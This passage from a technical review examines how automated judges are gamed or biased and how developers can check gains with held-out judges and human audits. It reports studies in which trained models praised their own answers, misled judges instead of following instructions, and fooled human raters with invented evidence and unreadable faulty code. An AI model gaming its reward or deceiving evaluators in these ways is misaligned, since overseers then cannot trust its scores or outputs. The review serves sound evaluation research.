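The planted bonus was large, equal to the clean score of 0.5 that an answer had to pass for Wang and colleagues to count it as successful. Real biases may be smaller and harder to find, but self-praise also appears without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models trained on rubric rewards that wrote in their answers that the answers were correct, and a judge that could give those answers high scores.

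The other test uses school mathematics because every problem has a known answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps, tested on 200 new problems.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
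|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judges' scores rose by 12 to 28 points, but none of that gain was real. Accuracy did not rise noticeably before it fell, so the early improvement in Gao and colleagues' curves does not always occur. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points on 500 problems, so the model was capable of improving. An even smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward, so its results can't be attributed to the judge.

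Better judges limited the damage but did not produce a gain. One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A judge that mostly checks whether a solution looks plausible can easily miss such errors, and training then rewards the model for making more of them.

### What carries over to choosing from a fixed pool

The ordinary winner's curse applies at any level of pressure. For a fixed pool, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how large the exaggeration can be. If the judge's errors are light-tailed and average zero, then for K candidates:

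expected exaggeration ≤ √(2 × v × ln(K))

The term v measures the spread of the judge's errors, and it equals their variance when the errors are normally distributed. In the earlier invented example, where the error variance is 5, the limit is 6.8 points for 100 candidates and 8.3 for 1,000, while the actual exaggeration was 4.2 and 5.4 points. Ten times as many candidates raise the limit by only 22%, so a modest search with a decent judge should not produce the collapses seen in training.

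This is because a fixed pool doesn't change in response to the judge. If a rare trick fools the judge and a developer draws 20 more answers, each one is no more likely to contain the trick than the earlier answers were. In reinforcement learning, one success makes the trick more common in later answers. If 1 in 1,000 answers contained it at first and each round doubled its frequency, more than half would contain it after nine rounds.

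Selecting from a fixed pool can still lower true reward, as it did in the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection suffers from reward hacking when n is large. But a developer who chooses among twenty prompts is far from that range, and each prompt's score averages hundreds of answers, so one answer that happens to fool the judge has little effect on it. The exploitation rates and lost points in this section are therefore poor estimates of what she would lose.

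Automatic prompt optimisers, such as the one Wahi described, and repeated rounds of preference training fall between the two, because each round builds on the last. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to such searches only if the judge's errors remain as well behaved after every round, which is hard to verify. They exclude training in which the model keeps changing, where that condition can fail. A developer who runs such a search can use the training studies' method of scoring the best candidate from every round with a second judge and looking for the round at which the two judges' scores start to diverge.

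## What does a second judge reveal, and what does it miss?

Comparing two judges' scores after every round catches exploitation only if the judges make different mistakes. A held-out judge may have learned from the same data as the selection judge, or from the selection judge. In the four-part score model, such a connection turns judge-specific bias (b), which a second judge removes, into shared bias (c), which remains. Two judges are independent for this purpose if knowing what one wrongly rewards doesn't help predict what the other wrongly rewards.

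### Judges that favour their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data.

- **Same model:** one model writes the data and judges the result.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two models started as a copy of the other or learned from its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are versions of one product line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and probably have much of their training data in common.

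In the main experiment, three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, which gave three "students", and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The teachers then judged the students' answers to questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, comparing two students at a time.

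If neither judge favours its own student, the two teachers should give about the same verdict on a pair. The leakage score measures how far they differ. For each student, the team calculates:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) ÷ that average

The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate against Gemini's student of 55.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini. The average is 45.95%, so the excess is 9.15 ÷ 45.95, or 19.9%. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, an excess of 16.9%. Each student therefore won under its own judge and lost under the other, and the leakage score is 18.4%.

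When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the change in win rate from switching judges, which is 18.3 points here. The crossed design's formula for judge overfitting gives the same 18.3 points if win rates replace gains.

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks, including later runs that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
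|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The larger scores are well beyond chance, and three repeats gave nearly the same numbers. The exact scores depend on the judge's instructions, however. Rewording the instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

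The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers, since they did no better than guessing when asked to pick them out. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the students did differ in ways a judge could reward without knowing the source. Much of the difference was style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, while the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

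### Why a score near zero is ambiguous

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies and have a leakage score of about zero, but this only shows that the two judges agreed about the two students. Suppose people would split evenly between the students, while both judges pick GPT-4o's student 65% of the time because of its formatting. The leakage score would be exactly zero because both judges give the same win rate, but that win rate would be 15 points too high.

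Llama's score with Claude is also near zero, though, and a shared taste can't explain both scores. If Llama had the same taste as both GPT-4o and Claude, those two would share a taste as well, and their score would be near zero instead of 10% to 12%. Perhaps Llama's answers have a less distinctive style, which gives a judge less to favour in its student's answers. This fits a small check in which three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against the annotators' majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

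### How close a relative is too close?

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Judge's relationship to the data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
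| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

For the inheritance rows, the first students wrote new training data, a fresh copy of Mistral learned from it, and the original teachers judged the result. The bias was almost as strong after this extra generation. A developer can therefore pick up a judge's preferences from a dataset without using that judge.

Judges from the same series still showed 38% of the bias found with identical models, which is a reason to give less weight to the rescoring in the SkillMix demonstration search, where GPT-4 checked choices made by GPT-4 Turbo. The figure for the older series may be too low because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50% and the leakage score towards zero.

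Diluting a teacher's data reduces the bias only in proportion to how much is replaced. The team replaced part of each teacher's 30,000 answers with text by people or by other models, so that the teacher's share ranged from 10% to 70%. The score rose with that share, and there was no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

How the student learns matters more. In the runs above, students copied the teacher's text through supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, each student first learned from data written by people and then wrote two answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better one. After DPO on those labels, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning. The score was −2.7% with no training and four of the teacher's answers as demonstrations in the prompt.

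This is mildly reassuring for developers who use a judge to select data, because a judge that only picks between a model's own answers seems to pass on much less of its preferences than a teacher whose text the model copies. It also slightly weakens the worry about GPT-4 Turbo judging prompts built from its own demonstrations. But a leakage score doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from bias. If preference training improved these students by only a few points, a bias of 5% could still account for much of the improvement.

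Telling GPT-4 to avoid self-preference didn't reduce its bias towards its student models. On comparisons labelled by people, its mistakes favoured those models by 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 points with it. A correction fitted to a separate set of labelled comparisons reduced the margin to 7.3 points.

### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Choosing a second judge from another company avoids the most obvious relationships, but the two judges may still err on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into an effective number of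 independent judges:

effective number = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

K is the actual number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be wrong on about 0.02%.

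Hard questions alone could produce this pattern, so Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06. Which company made a judge also mattered little. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, and so did having all nine reason step by step before answering. The panel included both judges from the law-exam study, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two judges whose errors overlapped most with everyone else's, so it is quite plausible that it and Qwen3-32B share a bias.

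Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, each with one answer labeled as better.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
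| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Both groups of leading models plus the small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three of the best judges from three companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Among the six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

Some of this correlation may come from bad labels. If each judge independently picks the worse answer 5% of the time and 3% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation is about 0.33, because judges who are right about a mislabelled pair all appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random and found that the correlation barely moved, but they tested small open judges, whose many real errors hide the effect. They also used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli avoided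 because language models had supplied some of its labels. The 0.56 is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

A leading model and a small open one had an error correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds adds the most independent evidence. But the mixture's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. Weak judges are independent partly because they make so many mistakes of their own. A small open model used as a held-out judge is less likely to repeat the selection judge's errors, but more questions are needed to distinguish a real gain from its noise.

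Correlated votes also make results look more certain than they are. In one category, the team drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten open judges preferred the labelled answers. The preference was significant in 79% of samples when each vote counted as a separate observation, and in 52% when each pair counted as one observation. A developer who scores 100 questions with ten judges should calculate the standard error from the 100 questions, not the 1,000 votes.

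### Do shared errors make a judge too generous?

Two models that fail on the same questions may also accept each other's wrong answers. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for this link among 18 models from six families. They first had the models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, and calculated an index of shared failure for every pair of models:

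index = average over questions of easiness × (F − expected probability that both fail)

F is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. The expected probability comes from how often each model fails on questions of similar difficulty. Easy questions get more weight because it is more surprising when both models fail on one. The team's second index measures how much more often two models choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity would predict. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were as closely linked as GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

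Three of the models then judged answers to different questions, in law and business. A judge's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are correct. If its precision is unusually low for one model, it is accepting too many of that model's mistakes. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the index of shared failures and 0.52 with the index of shared wrong options. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

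This may be partly because some of the judged models are weak. When a model makes more mistakes, the judge has more wrong answers to accept, which lowers precision even if the two are unrelated. The model also has more failures to share with the judge. The practical benefit was also small. When Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges with strong links to each other or to the model under test, accuracy rose by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote, compared with 3.4 points when they weighted judges by accuracy alone.

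### What a panel cancels

Averaging several judges is the usual answer to the bias of one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out which errors it removes. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions ten times each, and the same five judged all the answers. The team split the variance of a model's average score into four parts:

variance = V(question) ÷ n + V(answer) ÷ (n × m) + V(residual) ÷ (n × m × K) + V(judge) ÷ K × (T − K) ÷ (T − 1)

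Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers to each, and K is the number of judges drawn at random from a panel of T. V(judge) measures how much the judges differ in strictness. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge, the first three terms add up to 0.04 and the judge term is 0.95. Adding questions would reduce the 0.04 but not the 0.95. The judge term made up more than 94% of the variance for all five models.

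That percentage matters less to a developer measuring a gain, because a judge's overall strictness cancels when she subtracts the baseline score. But some judges were also harsher on some models than on others, which does affect comparisons. Three models came first, depending on the judge. A single judge drawn at random disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of trials, and extra answers did not reduce that disagreement.

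CyclicJudge rotates through the panel, with one judge scoring the first answer, another the second, and so on, so each judge scores an equal share of the answers and the total number of calls stays the same. With five calls per question, disagreement about the top model fell to 20%, compared with 33% when a random judge scored each answer and 27% when all five judges scored one answer per question. Rotation could also make prompt searches more robust without extra judge calls, provided that the same judge scores every candidate prompt's answer to a given question.

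All of these percentages measure disagreement with the panel's own average. If all five judges reward length too much, the average does too, and rotation reproduces that bias. Zhu and colleagues point this out.

In the invented example from the four-part model, suppose the developer picks the best of 100 candidates by the average score of five judges instead of one, and the noise stays the same. The variance of judge-specific bias then falls from 2 to 0.4.

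| Part of the winner's lead | One judge | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Shared judge bias | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Judge-specific bias | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Noise | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The panel chooses better, and the surviving share rises from 44% to 54%. But shared bias grows slightly, because it now makes up a larger part of the differences between candidates. The developer has also used five judges for selection, so none of them can serve as a held-out judge, and any sixth judge she finds may well have the same bias.

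### A gain that survived and was not real

The strongest evidence against relying on a second judge comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the study's "gold-standard" judge. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B against one of the small judges, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. On 1,000 held-out prompts, both judges' scores rose together, so checking whether the scores diverged would not have revealed a problem.

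The team then tested the trained model on Arena-Hard v2.0, which used different questions and a different judge, GPT-4.1. This judge compared each answer with another model's instead of marking it from 0 to 9. The trained model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, a far larger reasoning model, and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. But it scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another version, trained against a judge that compares answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, just behind o3 on both.

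These scores did not reflect good answers. The team read more than 100 outputs from the first model and found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to guard against this, but the outputs still misled it, and they misled GPT-4.1 too. The measures used in most papers would have shown nearly all of the gain surviving.

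However, the judges were not very independent of each other. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the team trained small judges on the scores alone, the models trained against them did badly when gpt-oss-120b judged them, so much of the carry-over seems to have depended on the written reasoning. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, would have been a more independent check, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

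The result also took a lot of optimisation. Scores from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before rising sharply, and two other base models trained in the same way scored much lower on Arena-Hard. A developer choosing among twenty prompts is unlikely to find anything similar by chance, but the result shows that a model can score highly with a new judge on new questions without any real improvement.

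### What a loss proves and what survival proves

A gain that shrinks under a held-out judge is evidence of judge overfitting only after the developer allows for how strongly each judge responds to real differences. In the MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Gemini 3 Flash 1.42 points above Llama 3.3, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored it only 0.15 points above. With Qwen as the held-out judge, almost any gain would seem to vanish. One remedy is to have both judges score a difference known to be real, such as that between the baseline's answers and a clearly stronger model's. If the held-out judge's score gap is a tenth of the selection judge's, a 1-point gain under the selection judge should show up as about 0.1 under the held-out judge, and only a smaller gain suggests overfitting. The judges may respond differently to other kinds of improvement, so running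 the search in both directions, with each judge selecting in turn, is still the better test.

A gain that survives is harder to interpret because it still includes the shared bias from the four-part model, even on fresh questions and with the judges' scores on a common scale. On average, it is therefore only an upper bound on the real gain. In a particular case it can fall below the real gain, because a held-out judge can happen to give too low a score to something that people like.

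Adding more judges can lower the upper bound on the real gain if their biases differ from those of the judges already used. But it can't show that the real gain is above zero, because a bias shared by all the judges would produce the same scores. Showing that requires a measure that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as questions with known answers or human opinions.

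## What do human audits add?

Human raters can reveal bias that automated judges share, because people don't have the preferences unique to those judges. In the invented example with 100 candidate prompts, a human audit could have exposed the 0.8 points of shared bias that remained after testing with fresh questions and a held-out judge.

### Running a sound audit

The developer first chooses her final prompt, then has the model answer fresh questions with both the old prompt and the new one. Raters see the two answers to each question side by side, in random order and without labels, and pick one or call a tie. Rating answers from prompts the search discarded can't replace this step, because the judge tends to overrate the winning prompt most.

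The developer should also oversample pairs on which two judges disagree, because people's verdicts there show which judge to trust. But shared bias lies mostly in the pairs on which the judges agree, so an audit of disagreements alone would miss it. Suppose the judges agree on 80% of pairs. The overall human preference is then:

0.8 × preference where the judges agree + 0.2 × preference where they disagree

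Drawing half of a 200-pair audit from the disagreements raises the standard error of the overall figure from about 3.5 points to 4.0, so it is better to draw most of the sample at random and add a smaller number of disagreements.

### How many comparisons does an audit need?

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real preference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If people prefer the new version in a fraction p of the pairs that aren't ties, the number of such pairs required is about:

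n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

This gives 47 untied pairs for a 70% preference, 194 for 60% and about 780 for 55%. Ties add to the total, so if raters call 40% of pairs a tie, the developer needs about 320 pairs to get 194 untied ones.

Published audits are usually smaller. The last column below gives the smallest preference each could detect with 80% power.

| Study | Pairs | Untied pairs | Detectable preference |
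|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 160 | 96 | 64% |
| Deita | 100 | 57 | 68% |
| URIAL, Mistral | 100 | 29 | 75% |
| URIAL, Llama | 100 | 25 | 77% |

In the Deita study, raters preferred the selected data in 60% of untied pairs. If the true rate was 60%, an audit of this size had only about a 30% chance of a significant result. The URIAL audits are more informative than their untied pairs alone, because their many ties are also evidence that the two systems were close. As with automated judges, repeated votes on the same pairs aren't independent, so the 425 votes on 100 instructions in the study of long training examples provide less information than votes on 425 separate pairs would.

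Measuring the surviving share takes far more data than detecting a preference. Suppose the judge prefers the new version in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in 60%. The judge's preference is then 20 points above an even split and the human preference is 10 points above, so the surviving share is 50%. With 194 untied pairs, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 15% to 85%, even if we treat the judge's figure as exact. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 2,300 pairs.

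### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

A developer who can't afford thousands of human comparisons can use a smaller number to correct the judge's scores. The method is called prediction-powered inference. People label a small random sample of pairs, and the judge scores those pairs and a much larger set. Each verdict is 1 if it favours the new version and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the human preference is:

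estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled pairs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled pairs

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimator is unbiased for any sizes of the two samples, provided they are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Suppose the judge prefers the new version in 70% of 2,000 unlabelled pairs. On 200 further pairs, the judge prefers it in 142 (71%) and people prefer it in 122 (61%). Subtracting this 10-point gap from 70% gives an estimated human preference rate of 60%.

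The variance of the estimate is:

Var(judge) ÷ N + Var(human − judge) ÷ n

N is the number of unlabelled pairs and n is the number of labelled pairs. If the judge and the raters disagree on 40 of the 200 labelled pairs, the standard error is 3.2 points. It would be 3.4 points with the human labels alone, so the 2,000 judge verdicts reduce it only slightly.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a weighted version that does better. This version averages the corrected estimate with the plain human average, and gives the corrected estimate more weight when the judge's verdicts track the human ones closely. In the example, the best weight is 0.56 and the standard error falls to 2.9 points. The 200 human labels then give about the same precision as 285 would without the judge.

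### The limit on the saving

More judge scores can't increase the saving without limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are simply right or wrong, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.33, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, 200 human labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 300 human labels would alone.

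Their main result is that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. This condition is meant to describe a new model that is at least as good at the task as the judge is at judging it. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Savings can therefore be larger when judging is much easier than the task, or when the tested model is weak.

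A prompt comparison often doesn't meet the condition for the limit of two. The example doesn't meet it because the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the new version wins 61%. The saving is still below two because the correlation is modest. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the largest possible saving also stayed below two in almost every case that Dorner and colleagues examined with right-or-wrong verdicts. The exception was leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

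They also show that a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still overstate or understate a win rate by as much as 20 points, if all its errors go the same way. In other cases, a judge with no overall bias saves no human labels, because the developer needs those labels to find out that the bias is zero.

Later studies found small savings or none. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that adding the scores left the typical standard deviation of the estimate unchanged and widened the confidence intervals. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the ratings. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used a public set of human preferences and found that uncalibrated judge scores gave considerably worse estimates than ignoring the judge. Rescaling the scores to match the human labels removed most of that loss.

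The limits above apply only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce noise. They use the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then estimate the model's failure rate within those ranges. Their best version cut mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and helped most when human labels were scarce.

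### Why the labels must come from the selected system

Selection changes the judge's error, so a correction measured on other outputs will be wrong for the winner. In the four-part model, the judge's bias is zero for the average candidate, so a developer who labelled answers from randomly chosen candidates would find nothing to correct. Yet the judge overrates the winner by 2.5 points even on fresh questions, with 0.8 from shared bias and 1.7 from the judge's own bias. Human labels on the winner's answers to those questions would let the developer correct for both, apart from sampling error.

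Dorner and colleagues likewise argue that, for models in general, a judge's bias can vary widely from one model to the next, so developers have to estimate it again for each one.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper approach. They fit the correction once, on one system, then label a small sample from every other system and calculate the average gap between the labels and the corrected scores. If the gap is clearly different from zero, the developer refits the correction or reports no score for that system. This check flagged the deliberately unhelpful answers on which their correction had failed.

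With labels on 5% of the prompts, Landesberg and Narayan ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of full labelling. That saving is much larger than the limit of two, but the two results measure different things. Landesberg and Narayan reuse one correction across five systems, which gives up the guarantee of no bias, and ranking systems is easier than measuring a gain. Their labels also came from GPT-5, and another OpenAI model may well predict GPT-5's scores more easily than people's opinions.

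### Do judged benchmarks still match human votes?

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote, which provides a check on benchmarks scored by automated judges. In a November 2025 study of language models as judges, Liu and colleagues compared several benchmarks with the Arena rankings of 23 models. The table gives each benchmark's rank correlation with the ordinary Arena ranking and with a version that adjusts for length and formatting. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers follow precise instructions.

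| Benchmark | Ordinary ranking | Style-controlled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| IFEval | 0.893 | 0.919 |

All the alignment benchmarks tested matched the Arena less closely than their makers had reported at release. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, the correlation fell from the reported 0.98 to 0.746. Part of that drop comes from using the style-controlled Arena ranking, so 0.815, the correlation without style control, is the fairer comparison.

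Liu and colleagues suggest that the models they tested are stronger and therefore harder to rank. Developers also had more than a year to tune models to AlpacaEval, which could produce the same drop. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

One of the 23 models, Tulu 2 DPO 70B, was trained on GPT-4's preference ratings in UltraFeedback. It came last in the style-controlled human ranking, and last or second to last on both versions of AlpacaEval and of Arena-Hard. So the automated judges and the human voters agreed about this model. But the human ranking doesn't include the model before preference training, so it can't show how much of the gain from that training people would notice.

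### How consistent are human raters?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. They disagreed on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of different strength, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. The second case is closer to comparing two prompts for the same model.

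Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.0% of the harder pairs when it judged both orders, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 43.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human figure, which also includes disagreement between two people.

Random inconsistency makes an audit less sensitive but doesn't create a false preference. Suppose people prefer the new version in 60% of pairs, and raters' independent errors produce conflicts on 33.2% of pairs. Each rater would then be wrong 21% of the time, which would lower the observed preference to about 56%. The audit would need about 580 untied pairs instead of 194. Feng and colleagues recorded an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison on the harder set, so 580 comparisons would take about 100 hours.

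Using the majority of three votes on each pair would cut the number of pairs needed to about 330 but would take nearly 1,000 votes. If fresh questions are plentiful, the developer should collect one vote on most pairs and repeat votes on only enough pairs to measure consistency.

### Can a trained model mislead people?

A bias that all raters share is more serious, because it doesn't average out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that stands in for human approval. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward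 came from two simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The team hired 35 people for the passages and 10 students for the programs, and sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters had ten minutes per program and three minutes per passage question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
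|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena-based reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the raters' own tests. An audit based on approval would have reported a real gain in all three cases.

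Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to normal training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't check the facts. The critics report that Wen's team considers the limited information part of the design.

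Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the Arena-based reward, this time with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the set-up. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study.

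Their criticism concerns how the model became misleading, and it gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects this large. But the raters still approved more wrong answers once the arguments became more persuasive. Choosing between prompts is less likely to produce persuasive wrong answers, but an auditor should still give raters enough time and the material they need to check facts. The auditor can also include some questions with known answers to measure how often raters approve a wrong one. If crowd workers do most of the rating, a small sample of expert labels can correct their scores, just as human labels correct a judge's.

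### Selecting on human votes

Human votes also lose value as a check once developers use them to choose between models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models in Chatbot Arena, led the study.

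The winner's curse applies to human audits as it does to an automated judge. The top scorer among 27 equally good models will score about two standard errors above their average by luck. If each score has a 95% interval of about 20 points either side, this lead is about 20 points.

Training on Arena data can also raise scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a training set from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its questions from Arena but uses an automated judge, so this result doesn't show how much human ratings of the answers would have improved.

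Arena, which runs the site, responded that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also disputes the claim that identical models received substantially different scores, because scores such as 1069 and 1054 have overlapping confidence intervals. That is a fair answer to a charge of inconsistency, but a company that publishes the best of many scores exploits chance differences of this size.

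Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions privately, but if a model collected votes before its release, its score stays marked as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release.

New votes remove the luck that helped a version win, but not any advantage it gained from suiting this group of voters, who may reward a friendly tone or a confident answer more than the developer's own users would. Testing for that advantage requires different raters as well as new questions.

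The same problem can arise in a private audit. If the developer dislikes the result, revises her prompt and asks the same people again, their votes become part of the selection. She can keep the final check independent by reserving some questions and raters until she has stopped making changes.

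## What should a paper report?

Readers can account for the effects of data selection only if a paper explains how its authors chose their data and checked the result. Official guidance warns against reporting results on the questions used for tuning, but the most detailed recent example has no similar rule against reporting scores from the judge used for tuning.

### What existing rules ask for

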